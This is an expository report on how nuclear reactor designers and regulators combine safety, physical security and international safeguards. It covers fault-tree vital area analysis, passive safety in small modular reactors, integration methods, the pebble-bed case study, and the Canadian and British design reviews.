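A cooling train is a set of pumps, valves and pipes that can cool the reactor by itself. Plants have several, and putting them in separate rooms helps against sabotage as well as fire and flood. Separating them also gives the guards more rooms to protect, and security planners use safety analysis to decide which rooms matter.

Varnado and Ortiz (1979), in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification*, described an early version of the method at Sandia. By the following year, analysts had applied it to about 30 US plants, according to Varnado and Haarman (1980), in *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. The present version has four steps:

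1. Analysts take the fault trees from the probabilistic safety assessment, which show the combinations of failures that lead to core damage.
2. They set the probability of the malicious event to one and calculate the conditional probability of core damage given that event.
3. They replace each component in the tree with the room or rooms from which someone could disable it.
4. They work out which combinations of rooms would be enough for an attacker, and then the smallest set of rooms whose protection would block every combination.

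The last step in Sandia's *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005) is to swap "and" and "or" throughout the fault tree, which produces its logical opposite. The new tree shows what the guards have to prevent instead of what the attacker has to achieve.

Take a reactor with two cooling trains, A and B, that depend on the same power supply, P. It loses cooling if A and B both fail, or if P fails:

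loss of cooling = (A and B) or P

Suppose each train fails 1 percent of the time when needed and the supply fails 0.01 percent of the time, these failures are independent, and losing cooling leads to core damage. If an attack cuts the plant's outside power but leaves this equipment undamaged, the probability of core damage is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001, or 1 in 5,000. If the attacker also wrecks train A, core damage occurs if either train B or the supply fails, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

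| Layout | Core damage if the attacker wrecks A's room | Core damage if the attacker wrecks P's room | What the attacker must reach | What the guards must protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and P in separate rooms | 1% | 100% | Both train rooms, or the supply room | The supply room and one train room |
| A and B together, P separate | 100% | 100% | Either of the two rooms | Both rooms |
| Each train in its own room with its own supply | 1% | (no shared supply) | Both rooms | One room |

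Separating A from B makes an attack on a single train room a hundred times less likely to cause core damage. But it does not help against an attack on the shared supply room, and it does not reduce the minimum number of rooms to protect, which is two in the first two layouts. Giving each train its own supply is a larger improvement, because attacking any single room is then not enough to cause core damage. In principle, the guards could protect just one of the two rooms. Protecting both as separate vital areas, as the IAEA and the SMR Regulators' Forum suggest, costs more, but if the guards lose one room, they can still prevent core damage by holding the other.

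The arithmetic holds only if the trains have nothing else in common. If someone in the control room can switch off both, the control room belongs in the fault tree too. A burst pipe in one room can flood the next if a saboteur has blocked the drains. If train B is disassembled for maintenance, the attacker needs only A's room, so the IAEA asks analysts to consider outages as well as normal operation. An insider who looks after both trains can enter both rooms without breaking anything. Assigning different technicians to A and B would address this, but a small plant may not have enough staff.

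The IAEA works through an imaginary facility with two events that could start an accident and ten components spread over seven locations. Any of three combinations of locations would be enough for an attacker to succeed. There are six ways to block all three, and the smallest of these protect only two locations. A real nuclear power plant has a few hundred items on its list of equipment for a safe shutdown, so analysts use software, but the list of locations to protect may still be short.

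The IAEA warns that designating too many rooms as vital areas can harm safety, daily operation and emergency response, and raise costs. It recommends moving equipment that is not important to safety out of the vital areas, so that fewer people need access.

### Events too rare for the safety analysis

Safety analysts leave out very unlikely events to keep their models manageable, but an attacker can cause some of these events on purpose. If the safety analysis omits such an event, the security planner's list of places to protect may leave out the rooms connected with it.

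In the example, both trains might draw water from one concrete tank. If analysts expect the tank to rupture once in 100 million years, they may reasonably leave it out. For someone with explosives, however, the tank is a single target that stops all cooling. The correct equation for security is:

loss of cooling = (A and B) or P or T

where T is the tank. Guards who protect only the rooms from the first equation could do their job perfectly and still lose the reactor.

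The IAEA describes three kinds of event that safety analysts may have missed. The first requires an attacker's explosives to spread the material, because the plant has no energy source that could do so. The second requires several independent failures at once, which a coordinated attack can cause. The third involves material the analysis did not cover, such as used fuel or waste when analysts studied only the reactor core.

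Lowering the cut-off so that the model includes rarer events only partly solves the problem. The IAEA mentions this approach but cautions that the probabilities are uncertain and could lead planners to spend money in the wrong places. Larger accidents are usually rarer, but an attacker may choose the largest event available. For example, accidental airliner crashes into reactors are extremely unlikely, yet a state can still require protection against deliberate ones. The agency therefore recommends that engineers also inspect the plant's systems for sabotage opportunities, study similar plants and work backwards from a harmful release to everything that could cause it.

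Williams, Clark and colleagues give two examples of equipment that analysts might overlook. An attack on a cooling tower could interrupt the water supply to the steam generators, although the safety analysis might link this problem only to the turbine building. Switches and transformers outside the main electrical buildings could also matter, and they suggest that some might need protection as vital areas. The IAEA tells analysts to assume that outside power has already failed, because it considers the loss practically impossible to prevent when an attacker can cut a power line far from the site. Money is better spent guarding the on-site supply than the switchyard, unless the switchyard also contains connections that the on-site supply depends on.

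### Passive safety is not passive security

Developers of small reactors say that passive safety would prevent large releases after an attack, and some expect to need fewer guards as a result. They have a strong financial reason to want fewer guards. Williams and colleagues point out in *Lessons Learned* that a country's design basis threat is unlikely to change because a reactor is smaller. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. Ten posts need about 50 people whether the plant produces 1,000 megawatts or 50 megawatts, so guarding costs 20 times as much per megawatt at the smaller plant.

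Their technical case rests on small inventories of radioactive material and long grace periods, the time between loss of cooling and fuel damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that both can matter. Its *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) proposed alternative security rules partly because some designs contain less material and would release it more slowly. For security, however, a small inventory is a much stronger argument than a long grace period.

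The IAEA's method begins with the inventory of radioactive material. Analysts assume that sabotage succeeds and ignore every measure that would prevent it or limit the damage. If the release would still be below the state's threshold for unacceptable consequences, no further sabotage analysis is necessary. An attacker cannot change this result, because sabotage cannot release more material than the site contains. But analysts have to count everything on the site, including used fuel stored nearby. Twelve 50-megawatt modules contain roughly as much radioactive material as one 600-megawatt reactor, so the small size of each module limits the possible release only if one attack cannot damage several of them.

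A grace period depends on equipment that an attacker can damage. Natural circulation needs intact pipes and a pool of water or an open air duct to carry the heat away, and someone could drain the pool or block the duct. Williams and colleagues note that safety assessments tend to omit passive systems because these systems have no moving parts to fail, so a list of vital areas based on those assessments will omit them too. They conclude that "passive safety does not equate to passive security". Inherent features, such as fuel that reacts more slowly as it heats up, should be harder to disable because they do not rely on separate equipment.

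According to the SMR Regulators' Forum, developers also claim that core damage would be 100 times less frequent in small reactors than in large ones. That figure covers accidents and depends partly on how rarely pipes break and pumps fail, which is irrelevant when an attacker breaks them. The useful measure for security is the conditional probability of core damage after an attack. This could be high even for a reactor with an excellent accident record if all its cooling depended on one pool.

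The Forum therefore expects developers to justify their claims in a security risk assessment. They have to identify the targets and threats, show which risks the design removes, and test the remaining protection against attack scenarios. They must also list any remaining risks in the assessment and explain how the operator will deal with them.

*The Application of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Security* (Gregoire, 2023) makes a more careful version of the developers' argument. Gregoire, who works for the reactor company Moltex Energy, proposes designing plants with as few vital areas as possible, ideally none. One way is to divide radioactive material among compartments so that an attack on any one of them can release only a little. Gregoire also argues that detection, delay and response form one layer of defence instead of three, because an attacker who defeats any of them may defeat the whole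 system. Fences and guards do little against insiders or missiles, whereas a plant that can withstand damage offers some protection against both. This is a good reason to invest in robust design but a weaker reason to remove guards, since the design would then be the only layer of defence.

US rules have nevertheless been moving towards lighter requirements. An industry group proposed criteria based on consequences in 2016, and the NRC's commissioners approved work on a limited rule in 2018. Industry commenters supported the idea, while members of the public and a non-governmental organization opposed it. In April 2022 an NRC security specialist formally disagreed with the draft rule, and the agency closed the case without requiring changes. Part 53, the licensing framework for new reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, includes graded security requirements.

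The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules, for both existing and new reactors, with criteria for what security must achieve. The agency expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and working hours, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Criteria of this kind give developers more freedom to rely on passive features. They also make the quality of the security assessment more important, because there are fewer fixed requirements to fall back on if the assessment is wrong.

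### Time for help to arrive

A long grace period would give an off-site force more time to reach a small reactor. Williams and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned*, consider it difficult for the force to arrive within one hour but much more realistic within eight. Standard vital area analysis gives no credit for this extra time. It assumes that core damage is imminent as soon as an attacker sabotages a vital area, an assumption that Cohn, Sandt and colleagues criticize in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*.

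Suppose a reactor has a grace period of 24 hours, meaning it can go that long without active cooling. Attackers disable the cooling. An outside force arrives after eight hours and takes two more to clear the building, and engineers then need six to restore cooling. They finish after 16 hours, with eight to spare. But if the attackers have also drained half the water that absorbs the heat, the grace period might be only 12 hours, and the engineers would finish four hours too late. Designers therefore have to calculate the grace period for the plant as attackers might leave it, which may be much shorter than the grace period after an accident.

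Repairs may also take longer after an attack than after an accident. The IAEA advises against counting on mobile pumps or generators until staff have connected and started them, and asks planners to consider whether staff could do this with attackers still on the site. An insider may stay behind to disrupt the work. Spare connection points in different parts of the plant would help if the same attack could not destroy them all.

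The plant also needs an alarm that can still alert off-site forces after attackers have cut the main communication lines. The reactors that would benefit most from outside help may be at remote sites, where help would probably take more than eight hours to arrive in bad weather.

A long grace period is useful mainly against indirect sabotage, in which the attacker disables cooling and the fuel's own heat does the damage. Explosives placed against used fuel could spread radioactive material at once, and thieves can leave within minutes. A plant that replaces most of its guards with an off-site force therefore still needs a way to stop direct attacks and theft, such as very strong barriers around the fuel.

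### Compact and underground layouts

Compact reactors resist earthquakes better, are smaller targets for a missile, and have fewer areas to guard. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping the reactor and its used fuel close together, so that a small security force can concentrate on one place with few entrances. They suggest that remotely operated weapons could partly make up for having fewer guards, although these would add another system that needs power, communications and protection from hackers.

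The SMR Regulators' Forum warns that an attacker might destroy all the targets and safety equipment at once if they are close together. Fault trees show how to reconcile this warning with the advice to keep targets together. An attacker could succeed by hitting either the reactor or the used fuel, so the guards have to protect both wherever they are, and putting them in one place saves effort. But the attacker has to disable both cooling trains, A and B, so moving them together gives him one target instead of two.

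If designers move the shared supply P into pump A's room, every attack that stops cooling has to include that room, so the guards can protect one room instead of two. But a fire in pump A would then destroy the supply for both trains. Giving each train its own supply avoids this conflict but takes up space that a compact building may not have.

Underground construction protects a reactor from aircraft and leaves inspectors with fewer exits to watch. The reactor's heat must still reach the surface through pipes or ducts, which an attacker might find there. If attackers get inside and hold the only entrance, the barriers meant to delay them will delay guards and repair crews instead. A second protected entrance would help both rescuers and guards but would reduce the saving that made the layout attractive.

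## Methods for finding conflicts during design

Designers need to find conflicts early, because adding a second entrance to an underground reactor takes an afternoon on a drawing but perhaps a year once the concrete has set. Most official guidance, however, treats safety, security and safeguards separately. The SMR Regulators' Forum reviewed three methods for combining them and described the methods as mainly conceptual and only partially integrated. Other research groups have developed more methods, and some have tested theirs on a hypothetical plant or shipment.

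### Marking up the safeguards agreements

The simplest method needs only the text of the IAEA's two model agreements, the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Sanders and colleagues marked each article as a conflict, a synergy, both or neither, based on two kinds of access, to material and to information. They did this once against security and once against safety. The table counts their marks for the first 97 articles of the comprehensive agreement; the rest are definitions.

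| Marks | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict and synergy with both security and safety | 38 | Inspectors' access to material and information |
| Synergy with both | 21 | Advance notice of inspections |
| Not applicable | 21 | Visas for inspectors |
| Conflict with security, synergy with safety | 11 | Accounting records |
| Conflict with both | 5 | Unannounced inspections |
| Conflict and synergy with security, synergy with safety | 1 | Clarifying a report to the IAEA |

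The marks for the largest group are of little use to a designer, since almost any inspection can both help and hinder. The 11 articles that conflict only with security are more useful. They all concern records and reports, which safety staff can use but security staff want few people to see. A designer might give safety staff the quantities in each room but not the dates of shipments.

Sanders and colleagues call their marks subjective and say that conflicts become clearer as requirements become more specific. A second team could mark the same articles independently, and any disagreements would show where the result depends on judgement. A larger weakness is that the method compares safeguards articles with safety and security but never compares safety with security, so it would miss the conflict over the locked pump room.

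### Checking each change against the other disciplines

Badwan and Demuth (2014), in *Application of Framework for Integrating Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3Ss) into Design*, tried out a method that works on the design itself. They developed it at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States for used fuel stores. The full version, as the SMR Regulators' Forum summarizes it, has three steps:

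1. Merge domestic nuclear material accounting with the arrangements for IAEA inspectors into one safeguards design.
2. Fit the safety design to the security design and, separately, to the safeguards design.
3. Combine the two results.

Safety is at the centre because its requirements are the most complex. Between the preliminary and the final design, engineers carry out a "response analysis", checking how a change proposed by one discipline affects the others. If a new safety feature would stop a security measure from working, they modify the feature and check again. They finish when the design meets every performance objective and they have reduced risks and costs as far as they can.

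Badwan and Demuth tried the approach on the access control system of a fuel store. They covered only security and material accounting and left safety for later. Their accounting requirements came from US domestic rules, so the trial did not test how well the approach handles the needs of IAEA inspectors.

They began with the system's goals, which are to keep weapons and explosives out and nuclear material in. They then took detailed requirements from US regulatory guides. For example, a radiation monitor at the exit should detect half a gram of plutonium inside 3 millimetres of brass with 90 percent confidence and have a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. A firearms detector may have a false alarm rate of up to 10 percent.

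Next, they looked for criteria that serve both security and accounting, and found two. Exit searches should combine radiation and metal detectors, since metal that shields the radiation can set off the metal detector. The detectors should also leave no room for anyone to pass an object over, under or around them.

The shared criteria go into the conceptual design, and trade studies then compare the options by cost, staffing and reliability. For example, if 200 people leave at the end of a shift through a metal detector with a 10 percent false alarm rate, guards would search about 20 of them because of false alarms. At three minutes each, the searches would take an hour per shift, so a second lane or a less sensitive setting may be worth considering. The radiation monitor would cause one false alarm every five shifts. Badwan and Demuth list the options that a trade study should compare but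 do not carry one out. Finally, a performance assessment traces each requirement through the design to confirm that it is still there.

The same radiation monitor can illustrate how a response analysis would bring in safety. Its alarm threshold is

T = B + k√B

where B is the average background count and k is a number chosen to limit false alarms. Suppose k is 4 and the background is 100 counts per second, so the alarm sounds at 140. A safety engineer then proposes moving the loaded casks closer to the exit, to shorten the distance over which a crane has to carry them. This raises the background to 400 and the threshold to 480. A person carrying nuclear material now has to add 80 counts instead of 40 to trigger the alarm, so roughly twice as much could get through. The engineers might add a shielding wall between the casks and the monitor, and then check that the wall does not narrow the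 escape route.

Badwan and Demuth concluded that early integration has "very limited benefits" for a fuel store, because access control and surveillance there are already well understood. They expect substantial benefits at reprocessing plants but give no cost figures for either type of facility.

The order of the steps can also force engineers to repeat work. In step 2 they compare safety with security and safety with safeguards, but they do not compare security with safeguards until step 3. By then they may have placed a wall to suit safety and security and a camera to suit safety and safeguards. If the wall blocks the camera, they would have to go back to step 2.

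### Bow-ties and provision trees

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, such as the loss of cooling in a fuel pool. The event's causes fan out to the left and its consequences to the right. Engineers add preventive measures on the left and measures that limit the harm on the right. One diagram can cover both accidents and attacks, because a failed pump, a flood and a saboteur can all lead to the same event.

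The SMR Regulators' Forum expects bow-ties to give developers and regulators a more complete picture of a plant's risks, but says they do not guide the development of the design. Bow-ties can also hide conflicts. A lock on the pump room goes on the left side of the diagram, as a barrier to the saboteur. The lock also delays an operator bringing emergency water, but the diagram shows that delay only if somebody thinks to add it on the right. Diversion by a state needs a separate diagram, because the state can remove fuel from a pool without any loss of cooling.

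Engineers can use objective provision trees, developed by a working group of the Generation IV International Forum, at every stage of design. The forum is an international collaboration on new types of reactor. Engineers draw a tree for each safety function at each level of defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection, from preventing faults to limiting the harm from a severe accident. They work down from the function to the measures that protect it. Security planners can use the same structure.

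| Part of the tree | Accident | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Remove heat from the fuel | Protect vital equipment |
| Challenge | Something interrupts the path by which heat leaves | Someone attempts sabotage |
| Mechanism | Loss of coolant | Sabotage during normal operation |
| Provisions | Conservative design, earthquake resistance | Procedures, barriers, guards |
| Objective | Keep any reduction in flow within the allowed limit | Intercept the attacker before he reaches the equipment |

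The SMR Regulators' Forum reproduces an example by Ammirabile and Fiorini about protecting the system that cools the reactor after shutdown. The challenge is sabotage of the path that carries heat away, and the tree has branches for attacks from inside, from outside and from both at once. The first of its two provisions is that guards intervene, and how well this works depends on how early someone detects the attack and how quickly the guards arrive. The second is that operators meanwhile identify and switch to a cooling path that the attacker has not targeted.

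The second provision works only if the plant has another independent path. Engineers have to move from the security tree to the safety trees to check for one. If they find none, they must add one and redesign the plant. The method is therefore good at revealing missing protection.

The method is less good at revealing where a protection for one purpose interferes with another. A lock is a sensible provision in a security tree, and quick access is a sensible one in a safety tree, so the conflict becomes visible only when someone compares the two trees. The published example also leaves out safeguards, although the SMR Regulators' Forum thinks the method could cover them. In a safeguards tree, the function might be to keep every fuel assembly countable, with a blocked camera as a challenge and a second camera as a provision. The IAEA supports using the trees for safety assessment, but its support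 does not extend to security.

### Four types of interaction

Researchers at Sandia start from the interactions between the disciplines. *A Systems-Theoretic Framing for an Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, and Security* (Williams, Cipiti and Evans, 2021) sorts these into four types and gives each a design goal. The examples in the table come from that paper and from *Lessons Learned*, in which Williams and colleagues apply the scheme to small reactors.

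| Type | Meaning | Design goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependency | Work in one discipline directly affects another | Identify, then decouple or reconcile | Safety inspectors at a border also carry out safeguards checks on a reactor in transit |
| Conflict | The aims of two disciplines work against each other | Identify, then eliminate or reconcile | Grouping the critical equipment saves guards but leaves other equipment exposed |
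| Gap | Nobody has dealt with a risk | Identify, then eliminate or reconcile | The safety analysis omits passive systems, so the list of vital areas does too |
| Leverage point | One measure helps two disciplines | Identify and exploit | The instrument that measures pebble burnup also helps to track the fuel |

Eliminating a conflict usually means changing equipment or layout, while reconciling it means writing procedures that staff practise regularly. Because the scheme includes gaps as a category, engineers also have to look for interactions that should exist but don't. None of the marks used by Sanders and colleagues represents a gap.

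The types can overlap. For example, a long grace period is a leverage point because it helps outside forces, but also a gap if nobody protects the pool that provides it. Engineers must notice an interaction before they can classify it.

Engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis to search for conflicts during design. They first draw a diagram of who controls what, then consider four ways each command could go wrong and what might cause each one. In *System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity in the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Williams, Osborn and colleagues (2017) applied the method to a hypothetical shipment of spent fuel. They knew of no earlier published use of it for safeguards.

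Take the command to unlock the emergency exits:

- If nobody gives it during a fire, people may be trapped.
- If someone gives it during an attack, intruders may get in.
- If it comes too late, people crowd against closed doors.
- If it stays in force too long, inspectors can't be sure that no material has left.

Analyzing one command has revealed problems for all three disciplines, more directly than any of the diagrams above would. However, the list of cases is long, and the method does not rank them. Fifty commands, each with four possible faults to consider for three disciplines, give 600 cases.

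### The pebble-bed case study

The Generation IV International Forum applied a different approach to a whole reactor. In a two-year project described by Renda and colleagues, 20 researchers from 11 organisations studied a hypothetical 200-megawatt (thermal) pebble-bed reactor, using a design from Idaho National Laboratory. Fuel pebbles enter the core at the top and leave at the bottom, and helium at about 60 times atmospheric pressure carries the heat to a steam generator.

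A pebble-bed reactor is a demanding test for safety, security and safeguards. Its fuel consists of a very large number of small, constantly moving items, so safeguarding it is more like safeguarding a fuel factory than an ordinary power reactor. The reactor may be able to shut down and stay cool without operators, which changes what guards have to protect. Engineers have studied such reactors for decades but have little practical experience of securing or inspecting them.

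The researchers divided the work into four stages:

1. **Describe the reactor.** They set out its layout, fuel handling and safety systems.
2. **Describe each discipline.** For safety, they listed the sources of radioactive material and the barriers around each. For security, they followed the usual procedure for designing physical protection. For safeguards, they organized the information in the way the IAEA requests it from designers, and divided the plant into three accounting areas.
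3. **Compare the disciplines in pairs.** They looked for interfaces between safety and security, security and safeguards, and safety and safeguards.
4. **Look for three-way interfaces.** They planned to characterize the interfaces from stage 3 and single out those that involve all three disciplines.

Renda and colleagues wrote during the third stage, when the group had completed an initial review of two of the pairs. For safety and security, they recommend keeping all safety and control equipment inside the reactor building and away from its outer walls. They also note that guards posted in radiation areas face restrictions on eating and drinking, making long shifts there unattractive. A designer who knows this early can reserve a clean room nearby.

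Their suggestion that good measurement and accounting, designed to strengthen security, could minimize the need for international safeguards is doubtful. Better accounts may reduce the inspectors' work, but inspectors would still have to check them independently.

The group has since finished its work. Van der Ende, Ammirabile and colleagues (2025) report in *A Case Study of 3S Interfaces in a Generation IV Advanced Modular* that the group identified and characterized two-way and three-way interfaces, and used them to develop guidelines that do not depend on reactor type. In its announcement of a webinar on the results, the Forum (GIF, 2025) traces conflicts and synergies to the space, time and resources that the three disciplines share, and expects this to matter most in compact reactors.

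The station that measures the pebbles' burnup could involve all three kinds of sharing. The operator's and the inspectors' instruments need room around the same pipe. Technicians may want to service the station during the same pause in fuel handling that inspectors need for calibration. Everyone may depend on a single signal. The scheme also covers the toppling IAEA cabinet, a problem of shared space that Sanders and colleagues' two kinds of access do not cover.

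Guidelines drawn from one reactor may not suit another. Cipiti (2026), in *Gen-IV Proliferation Resistance & Physical Protection Working Group Activities*, says the next study may be of a lead-cooled reactor. This would be a good test of the guidelines because the reactor's opaque coolant and fixed fuel assemblies would change almost everything about counting the fuel.

Cipiti also describes a study of reactor sites that the working group finished in December 2025 at the request of reactor vendors. The group considered one choice at a time, such as location or fuel enrichment, and noted how it affected security and the risk of proliferation. A site near a city has good data links for inspectors, but it is closer to airports, railways and protests. A remote site is harder to reach for both attackers and outside forces coming to help. This kind of list helps a vendor see the effects of a choice,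 but the vendor still has to decide how much each effect matters.

### Are three pairs enough?

The pebble-bed group compared pairs first for practical reasons. Designers know a lot about safety, less about security and almost nothing about safeguards. Renda and colleagues think that a fully integrated approach would require a change in design culture that takes many years, which would be too late for the current generation of small reactors. The group started with security because it has obvious links to safety, through sabotage, and to safeguards, through theft.

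The number of comparisons is another reason. If each discipline has 100 requirements, there are 30,000 pairs of requirements from different disciplines (3 × 100 × 100) but a million combinations of three (100 × 100 × 100), which is too many for any design team to discuss.

Some specialists go further and expect good pairwise work to be enough. Williams, Lawrence and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Leveraging the Benefits of Safety, Security, and (International) Safeguards*, record the comment "if we do each '2S' well, we will get 3S as a by-product". It comes from a February 2024 workshop for about 75 specialists, held by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. Another comment at the workshop was that everything is a trade-off and that people will miss things if they put their own discipline first.

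Systems theorists object to checking requirements only in pairs because of emergence, the principle that a system can behave in ways that its separate parts do not explain. For example, suppose that in a corridor 3 metres wide, safety requires 1.4 metres of clear width for escape, a security barrier takes up 1 metre, and an inspectors' cabinet takes up 0.9 metres. Any two of these fit, since the largest pair needs 2.4 metres, but all three need 3.3 metres. A team that checked only pairs would miss this conflict.

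Chains of events can cause the same problem. Suppose a fire alarm unlocks a set of inner doors. The safety and security teams accept this because guards will switch on floodlights and watch the doors. The security and safeguards teams know that the floodlights dazzle an inspection camera, but accept this because the lights are rarely on. The safety and safeguards teams see no connection between a fire alarm and a camera. But once the plant is running, every fire alarm interrupts the inspectors' record, and they may have to measure the fuel again.

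Good pairwise checks therefore do not guarantee that the whole design works. Designers can solve the corridor problem simply by keeping a running total of the floor space, time, power and staff that each discipline uses. Chains are harder to find, but the three teams would probably catch many of them by walking through a few complete scenarios together, such as a fire, an attack and a power cut.

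The published evidence for three-way effects is weaker than the argument for them. Williams and colleagues give three reactor examples in *Lessons Learned*, but only the one on burnup measurement describes a specific role for each discipline. For the other two, they say only that safeguards might face similar challenges. One of the two examples in the 2021 paper leaves out safeguards to concentrate on more urgent concerns.

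Sanders and colleagues found that specialists had studied safety and safeguards together far less often than they had studied either one with security. The workshop session on safeguards and safety likewise received only four feedback responses, compared with 22 for the session on safety and security. A team with limited time might find more new problems by examining safety and safeguards together than by looking for three-way effects.

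### What researchers have measured

Most of this work has produced lists of interfaces, and researchers have seldom measured whether finding them saved money or reduced risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *ONE Security* reports that reactor designers have done little to develop such methods themselves, despite the possible savings. The SMR Regulators' Forum warns that there may be too little reliable data on new reactors to support decisions based on risk.

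In a 2017 Sandia study of a spent fuel shipment, Williams, Osborn and colleagues simulated an attack on a train that had just derailed in an imaginary country. They linked two programs, one that calculates radiation doses and one that simulates the fight between guards and attackers, so that the severity of the accident affected the fight. The simulation followed 33,681 branches, or possible courses of events.

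| Notice given to local police | Guards defeat the attackers | Highest dose to an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 59% | 0.83 sieverts |
| Advance | 72% | 0.81 sieverts |

Advance notice brought police to the scene sooner and let people nearby evacuate earlier. It improved the guards' chances by 13 percentage points but reduced the dose by less than 2 percent, so a safety analyst working alone might have thought it hardly worthwhile. However, giving more people notice can also leak the route, which would weaken security.

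The study also found that wreckage from the derailment can slow attackers down, a link that separate analyses would have missed. The guards won 65 of 72 simulated fights without this delay and all 24 with it. The sample is too small to show how large the effect is. Even if the delay made no difference, guards who won at the 65-in-72 rate would win 24 fights in a row about 9 percent of the time. A severe derailment can also injure guards, which helps the attackers.

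The linked simulation covered only safety and security. Williams, Osborn and colleagues ran the safeguards program separately and explained how to add it. Their figures show that events in one discipline can change the results in another, but not that a team using the method would design a better or cheaper shipment.

Better measures of consequences would make such comparisons easier. Cipiti's working group is developing these measures for physical protection, including how far radioactive material could spread and whether the reactor can cool itself without power. The group is considering a report that would let vendors use them without a full analysis.

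Researchers could also test the methods on plants whose conflicts are already known, such as the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and the Olkiluoto 3 reactor. Teams that did not know the plants' history could each apply one method to the early drawings. To see which method is worth a designer's time, researchers could count the known conflicts each team found, the false warnings it raised and the hours it spent.

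## How regulators review safety, security and safeguards together

After a design team resolves a conflict, a regulator still has to accept the result. Regulators in Canada and Britain offer to review a reactor design before anyone applies for a licence to build it. The United States and Belgium also have rules that place duties on the plant's operator, but these duties may apply too late to influence the layout.

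### What an early review can change

Suppose a reviewer notices that the quickest route from the control room to the emergency pumps passes through two guarded doors. During early design, the vendor can move a staircase. Once a company has applied for a construction licence, moving it may mean repeating the earthquake, fire and radiation calculations that depend on the surrounding walls. After construction, the regulator can realistically ask only for better locks, more keys or an extra guard, and the operator pays for the guard as long as the plant runs.

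Early design changes matter more when a vendor plans to build many copies. According to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026), three of these 470-megawatt pressurized-water reactors are planned at Wylfa in Wales and up to 3,000 megawatts in the Czech Republic, which is about six more. A badly placed door in the standard design would be repeated in about nine reactors.

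If an early review takes place before anyone has chosen a site or an operator, reviewers don't know how long the police would take to arrive or who will run the local fire service. They can only check that the design leaves room for a guard post or a second vehicle gate.

### Canada's Vendor Design Review

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) offers vendors an optional review, which the SMR Regulators' Forum describes in three phases:

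1. **Intent to comply.** Staff check in general terms whether the design, and the vendor's way of designing, follow Canadian requirements.
2. **Pre-licensing assessment.** Staff look in more detail for fundamental barriers to licensing, including ones that could emerge later.
3. **Pre-construction follow-up.** The vendor chooses topics from the first two phases and has them checked against the requirements for a construction licence. It hopes that staff will then not need to revisit them in detail.

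The first two phases cover 19 focus areas. In Focus Area 15, "Robustness, safeguards and security", staff confirm that the vendor understands the CNSC's expectations and that the evolving design meets them. Checking the vendor's understanding separately is sensible, because if a vendor meets a requirement by accident, its next revision may no longer do so.

For this focus area, staff examine the design requirements for the reactor containment and other buildings, the protection against attack and the arrangements for nuclear material accounting. A multidisciplinary team identifies the interfaces among safety, security and safeguards and tells the vendor about any opportunities to integrate them. The Forum reports that CNSC staff already collaborate well on the reviews and the interfaces, but that integration needs more work.

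Security specialists and system engineers also work together on Focus Area 5, which covers control systems and emergency power. They consider physical attacks, cyberattacks and combinations of the two. For example, one attacker might disable a control system through its software while another damages the emergency power supply. If the specialists worked separately, a cyber specialist might assume that the power supply was intact, and a physical security specialist might assume that the control system was still working.

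The review does not certify a design, and its findings can become outdated. Holtec, a US vendor, completed the first phase in August 2020 with a 160-megawatt reactor and later raised the power to 300 megawatts. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reports in *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) that Holtec has not engaged with the CNSC since. Nearly doubling the power leaves more heat to remove after an attack, so reviewers would have to re-examine the cooling systems and the rooms that contain them.

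### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

ONR and the environmental regulators assess reactor designs for Great Britain through the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a voluntary process with up to three steps. The regulators first agree the scope with the vendor, then judge whether the design is fundamentally acceptable, and finally examine it in detail. According to Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment*, the regulators accept a design only at the end of Step 3, if it meets their standards for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection.

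According to ONR's *Active assessments*, the regulators issued statements on GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 in December 2025 and on Holtec's SMR-300 in March 2026. Both vendors had asked for only two steps of the assessment, so neither statement is a design acceptance.

Rolls-Royce SMR entered the GDA in April 2022 and chose all three steps. It is submitting a combined environment, safety, security and safeguards case, whose 33 chapters share one objective, "to protect people and the environment from harm". The security chapter, Rolls-Royce SMR's *Environment, Safety, Security and Safeguards Case Version 3, Tier 1, Chapter 32* (2025), includes a table of its links with the other chapters.

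The clearest conflict in that table is between security and fire safety. Rolls-Royce SMR expects that security measures might conflict with requirements for evacuation routes and emergency responders' entrances. It also wants security to support emergency planning where possible, for example by using access control records to search for missing people. It expects safeguards to overlap with security, but the table lists no specific conflict between them.

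Some of the company's design choices already reflect security advice. An earth bank, or berm, surrounds the plant, and an intruder might crawl through a wide drain beneath it. The designers therefore replaced large drains with several smaller pipes that carry the same flow. In a standard formula for drains, the flow through a full pipe grows with its diameter to the power 8/3, so matching the flow of a drain 1 metre wide would take about 40 pipes of 25 centimetres (4^(8/3)), although 16 would have the same total cross-sectional area. Narrow pipes also block more easily, so the engineers responsible for flood protection need to be involved in the decision.

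Experts review Rolls-Royce SMR's design at various stages. If they can't agree, the company may hold further technical reviews with all the relevant specialists. Unresolved disputes go to the next level of managerial, engineering or technical control. This procedure ensures that somebody decides, but it includes no guidance on how much security to give up for a shorter escape route. ONR could better judge the decision if the company also recorded the rejected argument.

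A second procedure prevents engineers from undoing an agreement by mistake. If an ordinary wall helps to delay intruders, the company records that function as a requirement for the wall, so an engineer who later wants to cut an opening for a cable will find it. The company's change process also requires that security specialists be told about design changes, and they may then repeat their analysis.

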